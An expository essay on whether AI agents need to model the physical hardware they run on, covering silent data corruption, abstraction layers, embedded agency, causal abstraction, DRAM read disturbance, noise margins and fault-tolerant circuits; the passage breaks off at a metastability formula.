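# Whether Advanced Agents Must Model the Physical Hardware Beneath Their Own Software

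## The agent, its software and the hardware underneath

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that takes in information, forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Artificial agents run as software on computers, so an agent that reasons about itself needs some description of its computer. It can treat the computer as an abstract machine, a set of states and rules that always does what its program specifies, or as a physical object with voltages, heat and wear that nearly always does. The dispute is over whether the abstract description is good enough for a capable agent or leaves it with errors it cannot find.

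Suppose an agent that books transport for a warehouse adds 19 crates and 23 crates, stores the sum, and reads it back an hour later to order a truck. The line of source code, something like "total = a + b", is correct. The sum, 42, is stored in binary as 101010. If a single memory cell changes state during that hour and turns the second digit from the left from 0 to 1, the agent reads 111010 and orders a truck for 58 crates.

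Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, divide the causes of such errors into transient and permanent faults. A transient fault occurs when a particle, such as a neutron from cosmic rays, releases enough charge in the silicon to flip a bit without damaging the chip. Permanent faults include manufacturing defects, wear and design mistakes, and they can corrupt the addition itself, before the agent stores anything. The team tested more than 3,000 Google servers already suspected of being faulty by repeating individual instructions on the same inputs inside ordinary programs and comparing the results. Integer addition sometimes gave wrong answers, but at fewer than one in two hundred of the places where it occurred in the program. Whether it failed depended largely on which instructions had run just before. Of the faulty servers the team examined most closely, only one repeated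 its error when the failing instruction ran by itself, so an agent that tested its own addition would usually have found nothing wrong.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor fault at Facebook that caused a database to lose files. A program computed the size of each compressed file before unpacking it and skipped any file of size zero. One core of one processor always computed 1.1 to the power 53, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 1.1 to the power 52 as 142. The program therefore treated some full files as empty and never wrote them out. The machine's logs showed no errors. This is called silent data corruption, meaning that hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down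 to 60.

Most system software assumes that processors are "fail-stop", meaning that they either compute correctly or halt. In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) calls that assumption a fiction and says that good manufacturing long protected programmers from its consequences. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) go further and write that microprocessors are "no longer entirely reliable".

### From electric fields to programs

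These events do not appear in source code because engineers describe a computer in layers, and each layer omits most of the detail of the layer below.

A computer's lowest level consists of electric and magnetic fields in and around small patches of metal and treated silicon. These fields vary continuously in space and time, and hardly anyone designs a computer by calculating with them directly. Engineers instead use a circuit diagram, in which each wire has a single voltage and each component follows a simple rule relating voltage to current. In MIT's *6.200 Lecture Notes*, the idealized model of a resistor omits all fields, the capacitor model omits the magnetic field, and the inductor model omits the electric field. The notes warn students that they will regularly meet circuits that require them to amend the model, for instance to account for fields from outside.

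The next step is to sort voltages into two bins, low and high, labeled 0 and 1. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of 0.01 and 0.02 volts, which both count as a logical zero, and adds that in rare cases noise in the wires is large enough to produce a wrong output. A signal's noise margin is the amount of disturbance it can take before that happens. Designers also divide continuous time into discrete steps. Voltages need a moment to settle after each change, so a clock ticks at fixed intervals and storage circuits record the settled values at each tick. A signal that arrives late can leave a wrong bit in storage even though every gate on its path works.

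Once there are only bits and ticks, a cluster of transistors can be treated as a logic gate. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Every other gate can be built from NAND gates. To add two binary digits, one gate computes the sum digit and another computes the carry. A row of such circuits, each passing its carry to the next, adds whole numbers, and the engineer can then ignore the gates and think only about addition. The numbers must fit in a fixed number of bits, however. An 8-bit register holds nothing above 255, so 200 plus 100 gives 44. Numbers with a fractional part lose their smallest digits instead. The next layer above arithmetic is the processor's instructions, such as "add the contents of these two registers", and the layer above that is programs, which a compiler translates into instructions.

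The abstract machine is the computer described at the level of instructions and above. The intended program is the computation the designers specified, which may differ from what the physical device does. The 8-bit sum of 44 belongs to the abstract machine, even if it surprises a careless programmer. Anyone with the code and the processor's manual can predict that sum, but they can't predict the truck for 58 crates.

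From logic gates upward, the steps between layers are exact. If every gate obeys its truth table, one can prove that the adder adds. The steps from fields to circuits and from circuits to bits are approximations that hold within some range of temperature, supply voltage and age. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* treats the exact abstractions of mathematics and computer science as an unusual corner case, since most abstractions that people use are inexact at the edges. Because a computer puts exact layers on top of inexact ones, a theorem about a program holds for the device only if the lower layers work as specified, a condition that the program does not state. When that condition fails, the result is one kind of leak, a case where a physical effect makes the abstract description wrong or incomplete.

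### Agents inside their environment

Standard theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes it easy to overlook the hardware its software runs on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same materials.

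Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations. It weights each one by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The calculation assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step, so it leaves out possible errors in AIXI's own future computation. AIXI also cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type dualistic.

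An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts like those of its surroundings. Every agent on a real computer fits this description. The warehouse agent has an official input channel for crate counts, but because its memory is ordinary matter, the neutron was able to change its stored sum without passing through that channel.

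An agent cannot model itself completely, down to the silicon. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of such agents, states that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Suppose the agent has N bits of memory, and so 2^N possible memory states. If it uses a smaller number of bits, n, to model its own current state, that model can take only 2^n forms, so some different states must share the same model. If it uses all N bits, it has no memory left to think with. Modelling its physical state would take even more memory, since a cell that stores one bit also has a voltage, a temperature and a history of wear, which take many bits to record.

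A program can contain its own complete source text, by quining, and a data structure can include itself through a pointer, as *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* observes. An agent may therefore know its intended program exactly. But it cannot also hold a full record of its momentary state, let alone of the matter that carries that state, so its self-model must leave something out. MIRI describes an agent in this situation as keeping several models of the same thing at different levels of accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, it mostly uses the ones that need less computation, and it has to decide when to switch to a finer one. It is unreasonable to expect an agent to have a complete physical model of itself, but that is no reason to leave the hardware out altogether, since a note that memory sometimes returns the wrong value takes up very little space.

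### The two positions

According to the blind-spot view, an agent that thinks of itself purely as an abstract machine makes systematic errors. Its model of itself does not include flipped bits, defective adders, or the effects its computation has on nearby equipment through heat or electrical noise. It therefore overlooks the same kinds of events every time, and more reasoning at the level of the program does not help, because that reasoning uses the same model. Theorists would say that the agent lacks realizability, meaning that the true world is not among the hypotheses it considers. An argument from computer security supports this view. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the hacker as someone who ignores the few tidy parts a system appears to consist of, studies the many parts it really consists of, and uses those to change the system at will. The essay concludes that "abstractions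 always leak". If so, an agent that cannot model the hardware beneath its own software is at a disadvantage against anyone who can, and the more ambitious its plans, the more it needs a physical account of the machine it runs on.

On the adequacy view, the abstract machine is a good model because engineers have spent decades designing hardware so that the details it leaves out almost never affect the result. An agent that attended to those details would spend effort on facts that make no difference to its decisions. To account for hardware errors, the agent can add a fault model to its abstract picture. This is a short description of which errors can occur, under what conditions and how often, without the physics behind them. Proponents accept exceptions at the margins, such as very large fleets of machines, very long computations, attackers with physical access, and tasks whose subject is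 the hardware itself, but they deny that these exceptions show anything wrong with the ordinary way of reasoning.

### What depends on the answer

The choice between these views affects how sure an agent can be of its own calculations. If the agent models itself as an abstract machine, then having computed that 19 and 23 make 42, it can assign that result probability 1. If it allows some small chance that the adder or the memory failed, it must assign the result a probability below 1, as it would for a weather forecast.

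It also affects the agent's self-trust, meaning its reliance on its stored conclusions and future computations. The warehouse agent acted on its stored sum without checking whether the sum had been corrupted. MIRI points out that an agent with long-term plans must be able to model how it will act in the future, and must have a certain trust in its future goals and reasoning. The essay is mainly about future selves that have learned and changed, but the question of trust also arises for a future self running on a failing processor.

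For planning, the main issue is the time and energy needed to guard against hardware errors by recomputing a sum, keeping a second copy or moving the work to another machine. An agent has no reason to take these precautions if it never considers hardware errors, but it would get little else done if it considered them constantly.

Safety arguments often start from the program. Experts who reported to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2003) on that year's electronic voting attended the compilation of the voting software from its published source code and compared the result with copies they took from the polling stations they visited. The programs matched, so the experts could give an assurance that the software contained no code for fraudulently influencing the count. That assurance concerned the intended program. The experts also ran a small test of the equipment itself by casting test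 votes in front of witnesses and reading the magnetic voting cards back on a different machine. An argument that an AI agent will never take some action, because no path through its code leads there, also starts from the program, and it protects people only if the hardware runs the code as written.

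## What it means to model the hardware

A computer runs its code as written when the description of it in terms of charges and voltages agrees with the description in terms of data and instructions. The theory of causal abstraction defines this agreement precisely. It deals with systems such as gases and brains, which people describe both by their many small parts and by a few large-scale quantities.

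A causal model is a list of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention sets one or more variables from outside and leaves the remaining equations alone. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed model and a simpler one agree about the effects of interventions. In one of their examples, the simpler model fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it increased the risk and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects, so a model that contains only the total cannot be right about both.

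### Two routes to one answer

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, state the condition for an exact abstraction in a form that comes to this:

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i))

Here L is the physical model and H is the abstract one. The context u is everything the physical model takes as given, such as the starting charges, the temperature and any passing neutron. The intervention i is a physical action, such as setting the voltage on a wire. The map τ turns a physical state into an abstract one, for example by reading each voltage as a 0 or a 1. The maps τ′ and ω do the same for contexts and interventions, respectively, so ω might turn that action into the instruction "read row 8". The equation must hold for every context and every allowed intervention.

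When the warehouse agent adds 19 and 23, an observer can let the circuits settle and read the final voltages as a number, or read the starting voltages as 19 and 23 and do the arithmetic. If the abstraction holds, both methods give 42. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact abstraction is transitive, so if gates exactly implement an adder and the adder exactly implements an instruction, the gates exactly implement the instruction.

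Their own definition compares probabilities of outcomes. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences. For example, an inverter is a gate that should turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose one fails and passes its input through unchanged. If its inputs are fair coin flips, it still outputs each digit half the time, so comparing output frequencies would not reveal the fault. Beckers and Halpern therefore also define a stricter relation, under which the two models must agree in each context separately.

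In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use computer hardware and the assembly code it implements as an example of an exact relation, calling the code "fully precise, but less detailed". The hardware in their example already operates on bits, so the example doesn't cover the step from voltages to bits. They also allow for physical states with no abstract counterpart, such as a voltage halfway between low and high, and count any such state as a failure of the abstraction.

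Here, a leak is a reachable physical state at which the two routes give different results. Which states are reachable depends on the interventions one allows. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds that allowing few interventions weakens the connection between the two models. An engineer can thus make almost any abstraction look exact by checking it against few enough interventions.

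### What reading a row of memory does to its neighbours

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Each capacitor sits in a cell with a transistor. The cells form rows, and a wire called a wordline runs along each row. To read a row, the computer raises the voltage on its wordline, which turns on the transistor in every cell and connects the capacitors to a second set of wires, the bitlines. Amplifiers then push each bitline to the full low or full high voltage. Lowering the wordline's voltage closes the row. Because the charge leaks, the computer refreshes every cell at regular intervals.

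In the abstract machine, reading row 8 returns its contents and leaves rows 7 and 9 unchanged. *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this assumption fails in real memory. If a program makes the memory open and close row 8 many times in quick succession, some cells in rows 7 and 9 gain or lose enough charge to flip, although nothing has opened those rows. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. *RowHammer* (2019) explains it as one case of a general problem that arises whenever two parts of a circuit that should be isolated interact strongly enough.

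Bai and colleagues trace the disturbance to three processes. Defects in the silicon near a wordline, known as traps, capture electrons while the row is open and release them when it closes, and some end up in a neighbouring cell. Neighbouring wordlines also act on each other like the plates of a capacitor, so switching one briefly makes the transistors on the next one leakier. Finally, while a row is open, the amplifiers hold the shared bitlines at full voltage, which speeds up leakage from the other cells on those bitlines. The team measured about a ninefold increase for a cell that stores a high voltage. Traps and coupling between wordlines affect only nearby rows, but bitlines carry the disturbance much further, even into adjoining blocks of the chip.

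Whether nearby bits flip depends on how long a row stays open each time, as well as how many times it is read. In tests at 85 °C, the team opened a row 80 million times for 36 nanoseconds each, and in a separate run 56,800 times for 70 microseconds each. Both runs took about four seconds and produced many flipped bits close to the row. The variant with long openings is called RowPress.

The abstract description omits trap occupancies and exact charges. Geiger and colleagues allow an abstraction to drop variables, but it stays exact only if the dropped variables make no difference to the ones it keeps. A single read of row 8 very nearly meets this condition. Over millions of reads, however, a cell in row 7 can lose charge steadily while its bit remains 1, so an agent that sees only bits gets no warning before the bit flips.

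### Kinds of leak

Some leaks are random faults. The neutron that changed 42 to 58 came from outside and was unrelated to the instructions the agent was running. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) mentions overheating and processor cache errors as further sources of hardware faults. In the equation above, such causes belong to the context u.

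Legal operations can also trigger faults. Rowhammer needs only reads, which every program may perform, so its trigger belongs to the intervention i. A legal operation also triggered the fault in the Facebook processor core that computed 1.1 to the power 53 as 0, though only because the core was defective. This matters to an agent because it has some control over its own operations. It can avoid reading the same memory row millions of times, for example, although its choice of instructions can't prevent a neutron strike.

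Finally, a computation can give the correct result and still have effects that the abstract machine leaves out, such as the time it takes or the heat it gives off. In the Spectre attacks, a processor runs ahead on a guess, discards the results, and leaves traces in its cache that reveal secret data through the timing of later reads. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish such attacks, which leak information, from Rowhammer, which corrupts memory directly. Whether a side effect makes the two routes disagree depends on what τ keeps. If τ keeps only the data that the first program computes, the routes agree. But if a second program times its own reads and stores the measurements, those numbers become part of memory. An abstract machine without any account of timing gives no value for them, so its description is incomplete even though every value it does give is correct.

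### Average error and worst-case error

Few abstractions are exact, so Beckers and colleagues offer several measures of how far apart the two routes end up, including the largest distance, the expected distance, and the probability of an error above a chosen size. Suppose that one stored sum in a billion flips from 42 to 58 and that no other errors occur. The largest error is 16 crates, enough to fill the wrong truck, but the expected error is only 16 billionths of a crate per order.

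Beckers and colleagues define an expected distance that averages over contexts but still takes the worst allowed intervention. Random faults therefore contribute almost nothing to the distance, but Rowhammer still matters because the worst intervention is the one that hammers a row. To make Rowhammer negligible too, one must also average over interventions, as Geiger and colleagues do with a probability distribution over expected interventions. Herrmann and colleagues note that ordinary programs seldom flip bits by accident, so the abstraction again looks very accurate under a distribution of ordinary programs. This average depends on how programs use memory as well as on the chip, so it can become wrong if the agent starts to use memory differently.

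Averaging is reasonable because, as Beckers and colleagues point out, "the whole point of an abstraction" is often to exclude rare boundary cases. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F does not consider the possibility that the heater will superheat one corner and freeze the rest, especially if the heater has a fan. For memory, we similarly assume that no program will open one row millions of times within a few seconds. This assumption is safe for most software, but no physical process in memory keeps it true the way a fan evens out a room's temperature by mixing the air.

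Average behaviour can also be a poor guide to which cell will fail. In simulations by Bai and colleagues, the charge a cell lost varied by orders of magnitude with the position of a single trap. They calibrated the simulated transistor on the average leakage of roughly 700,000 real ones, and they warn that matching this average does not establish when the first cells will flip. In their measurements, flips from 0 to 1 appeared after fewer openings, but flips from 1 to 0 were more numerous after many openings. They attribute the early flips to rare cells with unusually effective traps, so an engineer who studied only typical cells would get the direction of the first errors wrong.

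### Four grades of modelling

Agents can differ in how much they know about these failures. An agent with no hardware model assumes that a read always returns what the last write stored.

The next grade is a single error rate, such as one wrong read in a billion. This rate is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot work out that one way of using memory is riskier than another.

A fault model adds the conditions under which faults occur. A very simple one for Rowhammer is that a row may lose data once its neighbours have opened more than a certain number of times since the last refresh. This rule is short enough to add to a formal account of what programs do. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* that several existing simulators use little more than this count. The count is crude because keeping rows open for longer can reduce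 the number of openings needed to cause data loss by orders of magnitude. Their model represents each row by three kinds of cell and calculates how much disturbance each opening and closing adds. They fitted it to 24 memory modules from five manufacturers, using 72 measurements per module, then tested it on new rows and new timings. In these tests, 94.4% of its predictions were within about 15% of the measured values.

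But a good fault model does not transfer easily between modules. When Luo and colleagues took the parameters of one module and adjusted only the overall scale for each of the others, agreement fell to 55.5%. An agent that wants an accurate fault model would need measurements of its own memory, or of very similar chips. The fitted model was also weaker when rows had both long open periods and long closed periods. Only 75.9% of those predictions agreed, and the model overestimated the safe number of openings by 12.2% on average, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

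The most detailed grade is device physics, the fields, traps and currents that Bai and colleagues simulate. Luo and colleagues note that such simulations are not available for specific commercial chips and cannot run alongside a program's stream of memory accesses. More detail does not guarantee a correct answer either. *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance* (2025) compares device-level explanations with measurements and concludes that if the mechanism earlier studies proposed were the main one, hammering a row from both sides should flip bits only from 1 to 0. In the chips that Luo and colleagues tested, bits flipped in both directions.

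### Three senses of "must"

The claim that an agent must model its hardware can mean any of three things: that without such a model the agent will do worse at its own task, that it will be badly calibrated (its stated probabilities will not match how often it is right), or that other people will be less safe. Combined with the four grades, these senses give twelve claims, and a reader can consistently accept some and reject others.

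The claim that an agent must understand device physics to be competent is hard to defend unless its job is to design memory chips. The warehouse agent can book trucks very well without knowing anything about electron traps. It is more plausible that competence requires knowing a single error rate. An agent in the middle of a month-long computation needs some idea of how often hardware fails, based on measured fault rates, to decide how often to save its work.

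An agent with no hardware model is miscalibrated if it is certain of its sums, but if the chance of an error is only one in a billion, correcting this will change few decisions. Whether a single error rate is enough depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose that one read in a billion is wrong overall, but that all the errors follow heavy hammering, which precedes only one read in a million. The chance of an error after hammering is then one in a thousand. An agent that knows only the overall rate is right on average, but after hammering it underestimates the chance of an error by a factor of a million.

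The worst case matters more when other people's safety is at stake, since people harmed by a rare failure gain little from a good average. A fault model is easiest to justify here, particularly if the agent's own operations can trigger the fault. Engineers can hold this model instead of the agent and build a memory controller that limits how often a row opens between refreshes, so the agent can keep treating memory as reliable. Those engineers may need some device physics. Luo and colleagues took their three kinds of cell from device-level research, and when they replaced them with a single kind, agreement with the new measurements dropped from 94.4% to 54.0%.

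## How digital circuits keep their physics out of sight

Small disturbances in a DRAM cell can build up until the bit flips. They don't build up in a logic gate, because the gate draws current from the power supply to produce a fresh voltage close to the ideal level, even if its input voltage was some way off. Engineers call this signal restoration, and it is the main reason programmers can ignore voltages.

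### Noise margins and gain

Restoration depends on a design rule: a gate must output better signals than it must accept. Designers state the rule with four voltages. V_OL is the highest voltage that a gate may output as a 0, and V_OH is the lowest that it may output as a 1. V_IL is the highest input that every gate must treat as a 0, and V_IH is the lowest input that every gate must treat as a 1. The noise margins for the two digits are the differences:

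NM_0 = V_IL − V_OL

NM_1 = V_OH − V_IH

Suppose a chip runs on 1 volt, with V_OL = 0.10, V_IL = 0.35, V_IH = 0.65 and V_OH = 0.90. Both margins are 0.25 volts. If a gate sends a 0 as 0.08 volts and the wire picks up 0.20 volts of interference, the next gate receives 0.28 volts. That is below 0.35, so if the next gate is an inverter, it outputs a valid 1 of at least 0.90 volts, and the interference is gone. With 0.30 volts of interference, the inverter would receive 0.38 volts, and the design would no longer guarantee its output.

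A gate can do this only if it amplifies. Its gain is the size of the change in output voltage divided by the size of the change in input voltage that causes it. As the inverter's input rises from 0.35 to 0.65 volts, its output must fall from at least 0.90 to at most 0.10 volts, so its average gain is at least 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7. More generally, the two margins add up to (V_OH − V_OL) − (V_IH − V_IL). Both can be positive only if the output changes by more than the input across this transition region, which means an average gain above one. Outside the region, the average gain is below one. Inputs from 0 to 0.35 volts all produce outputs between 0.90 and 1 volt, so errors shrink.

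The principle also works when signals are not steady voltages. *Noise-based logic* (Kish, 2008) proposed circuits in which 0 and 1 are two independent random noises. Suppose the switches in such a gate err one percent of the time, so its output is 99 parts the right noise and one part the wrong one. The next gate measures each noise's share of the mixture and compares it with a threshold of one half. Both shares are far from the threshold, so the next gate uses the right value and the error goes no further.

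### Analog and digital chains

In a chain of analog stages, by contrast, every error stays in the signal. If each stage copies the voltage it receives and adds an independent random error of about 5 millivolts, the errors partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of the number of stages. After 10,000 stages it reaches 0.5 volts, half the supply voltage of the example chip. If every stage instead adds 5 millivolts in the same direction, the total reaches 0.5 volts after only 100 stages.

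In a chain of restoring gates, a 5-millivolt error vanishes at the next gate, so the signal is as clean at stage 10,000 as at stage 1. A single disturbance can still exceed the margin and turn one digit into the other, and the chance of this grows with the length of the chain. But Kish puts the error rate of normal digital logic below 10^−20, so the chance of an error across 10,000 gates in a row would still be below 10^−16.

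Restoration also destroys information. Inputs of 0.02 and 0.33 volts lead to nearly the same output, so the signals at later gates don't show how close the input came to the limit. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) describes digital encoding as a "hard filter" on microscopic states and contrasts it with living things, whose behaviour partly arises from small-scale fluctuations. Kiefer uses the contrast to argue that digital agents lack real motivation. That claim is much more contentious than the description of the hardware, which is sound. An agent that sees only bits therefore gets no warning of a sagging supply voltage or a worn transistor unless the designers have added a sensor or an error counter.

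### Errors from thermal noise

Heat keeps electrons in random motion, so the voltage on every wire fluctuates slightly. The typical size of the fluctuation, σ, is given by σ² = kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance of the wire and whatever it drives. For a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads at room temperature, σ is about 6.4 millivolts. Smaller circuits have less capacitance and therefore more voltage noise.

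To estimate how often such noise causes an error, Kish (2002), in *End of Moore's law*, used a formula for how often a random signal crosses a given level. In its simplified form it is:

errors per second per gate = (2/√3) × f × exp(−U²/2σ²)

Here f is the bandwidth, roughly the highest clock frequency the circuit could use, and U is the threshold the noise must reach to cause an error. For a chip with a billion gates and a bandwidth of 20 GHz, the factors in front of the exponential come to about 2.3 × 10^19. If U is 12 times σ, the exponential is exp(−72), or about 5.4 × 10^−32, and the whole chip makes one error in about 25,000 years. Lowering U to 8 times σ raises the exponential to exp(−32), or about 1.3 × 10^−14, and the chip then makes about 290,000 errors per second.

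| U/σ | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|
| 8 | 290,000 per second |
| 9 | 60 per second |
| 10 | one every 4 minutes |
| 11 | one every 3 months |
| 12 | one every 25,000 years |

Digital circuits are therefore very robust against thermal noise, and a little extra margin makes them much more reliable. A chip with a thousand times as many gates would need a ratio of only 12.6 to keep the same total error rate. Kim and Kish (2004), in *Error Rate in Current-Controlled Logic Processors with Shot Noise*, found a similar pattern when they applied the formula to circuits that represent bits as currents. With one error allowed per chip per year, the highest usable clock frequency hardly depended on the number of transistors, as long as each transistor's current stayed the same. But a small loss of margin also raises the error rate sharply, so a chip's past reliability is a poor guide to how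 it will perform under changed conditions. A chip that has run for years without an error could fail every few minutes after losing a sixth of its margin.

In a 2002 paper, Kish warned that thermal noise could abruptly end the shrinking of chips within six to eight years, because noise was growing while designers were lowering supply voltages to limit heat. Dumé (2002) reported the forecast for physicists in *Noise threatens Moore's Law*. The abrupt end did not come. In *Noise-based communication and computing* (2008), Kish pointed out that the forecast had assumed ever faster clocks, but clock frequencies had stopped rising at around 3 GHz. Slower clocks reduced the heat without changing the required noise margin, so voltages did not have to fall as far. Kish expected these higher voltages to shorten the working life of small transistors by strengthening the electric fields inside them.

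The formula itself is optimistic, at least for weak circuits. Van Brandt, Delvenne and Flandre (2024), in *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells*, tested it on simulated memory cells that store a bit in two inverters, each driving the other's input. The inverters hold each other in one of two stable states, but if noise pushes the voltages past a balance point between the states, the inverters drive them to the opposite state. The team ran the cells at 0.2 volts, far below a normal supply voltage, and shifted the transistors' characteristics to imitate manufacturing variation. A cell without any shifts had a noise margin of 61 millivolts. When shifts reduced the margin to 5 millivolts, the cell kept its bit for only about a millisecond on average. At 1 millivolt, the average was a few microseconds.

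For the cells that lasted longest, the formula overestimated the survival time by more than a factor of ten, and Van Brandt and colleagues expect larger errors for healthier cells. They attribute the error to the formula's assumption that the force pulling the voltages back to their proper levels grows steadily with distance. In a real cell, that force fades to zero at the balance point. *Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics* (2022) adds that at very low supply voltages, the usual bell-curve model of noise misjudges rare, large fluctuations.

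The 25,000-year figure is therefore only an indication of scale. If the true error rate were a million times higher, raising U/σ from 12 to 13.1 would make up the difference, so very high reliability is still plausible even if the formula is badly wrong. A large error in U/σ itself would undermine that conclusion, and interference, supply fluctuations and uneven manufacturing all use up part of the margin before thermal noise does.

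### Reliable computing from unreliable gates

Voltage restoration assumes that the gates themselves nearly always work. In lectures from 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, John von Neumann asked what one can build from gates that often fail. In the simplest version of his model, each gate outputs the wrong digit with probability ε, independently of the others. One of his examples is a memory that keeps a bit by sending it round a loop. After s rounds, the probability that the bit is still correct is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)^s. If ε is 0.5%, this probability falls to 50.3% after 500 rounds. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that information stored anywhere during such a computation decays and "must be actively maintained".

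Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs the digit that at least two of its inputs share. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Since the majority gate can also fail, the new error probability is:

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If gates fail 1% of the time and copies are wrong 5% of the time, one round of voting reduces the error from 5% to 1.7%, a second reduces it to 1.1%, and more rounds bring it down to about 1.03%. If the gates fail 20% of the time, the same starting error rises to 20.4%, then to 26.5%, and eventually to 50%, where the output is worthless. Voting holds the error at a stable level only if the gате failure rate, ε, is below 1/6. At higher failure rates, every starting error moves towards 50%.

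The final error can't fall below ε, because the output comes from one last gate that may fail. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all the wires carry a 1, as a 0 if nearly none do, and as undecided in between. Restoring units reduce the number of wires that disagree with the majority. The undecided range corresponds to the forbidden voltages between V_IL and V_IH, so the design applies the logic of noise margins to the share of wires carrying a 1 instead of to a voltage. According to Gács (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, the design turns a circuit of N components into one of order N log N, a modest increase that makes the circuit likely to work at any gate failure rate below the threshold.

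Later researchers determined how much noise is tolerable for other gates. Their exact results are for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) credits Hajek and Weller with establishing the threshold for three inputs, and Evans and Schulman with the general result for any odd number of inputs k:

β_k = 1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

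C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The formula gives a threshold of 1/6 for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. For two-input gates, the threshold is about 8.9%. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) notes that these constructions still follow von Neumann's pattern of alternating computation with error correction.

Making a circuit reliable despite noisy gates also makes it slower, because signals must pass through more layers of gates. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) works through a proof by Evans and Schulman that a noisy gate passes on only a limited fraction of the information about any input. If the gate corrupts 0s and 1s with equal probability ε, that fraction is at most (1 − 2ε)². Information therefore decays exponentially along each path,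 and the circuit needs many parallel paths to compensate. For three-input gates and a large number of inputs, the proof shows that a circuit must be at least 4% deeper than the noiseless minimum when ε is 1%, and 68% deeper when ε is 10%. When ε is above about 21%, no circuit of such gates can reliably compute a function that depends on many inputs.

The error rates of real gates are so far below these thresholds that ordinary processors need no bundles. The result matters to the dispute over hardware models because it shows that unreliable parts alone do not rule out a reliable abstract machine. An agent could run on gates that fail once in a hundred operations and still treat its program as very nearly exact. The weak premise is that gates fail independently. Von Neumann called it "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network. If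 a dip in the supply voltage makes two of three copies wrong at once, the majority gate outputs the wrong digit even if the gate itself works perfectly. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and it also limits voting between whole computers.

### Decisions that can take too long

Margins work because a settled signal lies in one of two separate ranges. A signal from outside the computer may not have settled when the processor samples it, because a network card, a sensor or another chip with its own clock can change its output at any moment. The sampling circuit may then get stuck at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which engineers call metastability. This can also happen in a circuit that must determine which of two nearly simultaneous requests came first.

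*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) explains why no design can guarantee that a circuit settles on a 0 or a 1 in a fixed time. The title refers to a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose a circuit outputs a 1 if a signal arrives early enough and a 0 if it arrives late enough. In physics, the voltage at any fixed time after sampling is a continuous function of the arrival time. As the arrival time moves from early to late, the voltage must therefore pass through every value between those for 1 and 0. So however long the circuit has to settle, some range of arrival times leaves it unsettled. More generally, no system can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a bounded time.

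The common suggestion of adding a rule for the undecided case, such as "if in doubt, output 0", does not solve the problem, because the circuit must then decide whether it is in doubt, and the same argument applies to that decision. Random noise does not help either. It makes a circuit very hard to balance on purpose, but it is as likely to keep an accidentally balanced circuit balanced as to unbalance it.

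In Lamport's example, a 1 is 5 volts and the undecided circuit outputs 2.5 volts, which some circuits read as a 0 and others as a 1. One part of a processor might then begin to handle a message from the network while another part continues as if no message had arrived, a situation that corresponds to no state of the abstract machine.

Designers can still make the event as rare as they like. The sampling circuit has a balance point like that of the memory cell, and its gain drives the voltage away from that point exponentially, by a factor of e in each time constant τ. To be still undecided after a waiting time t, the circuit must have started within a window around the balance point that shrinks as e^(−t/τ). This gives the standard formula for the mean time between failures:

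MTBF = e^(t/τ) / (T_w × f_c × f_d)

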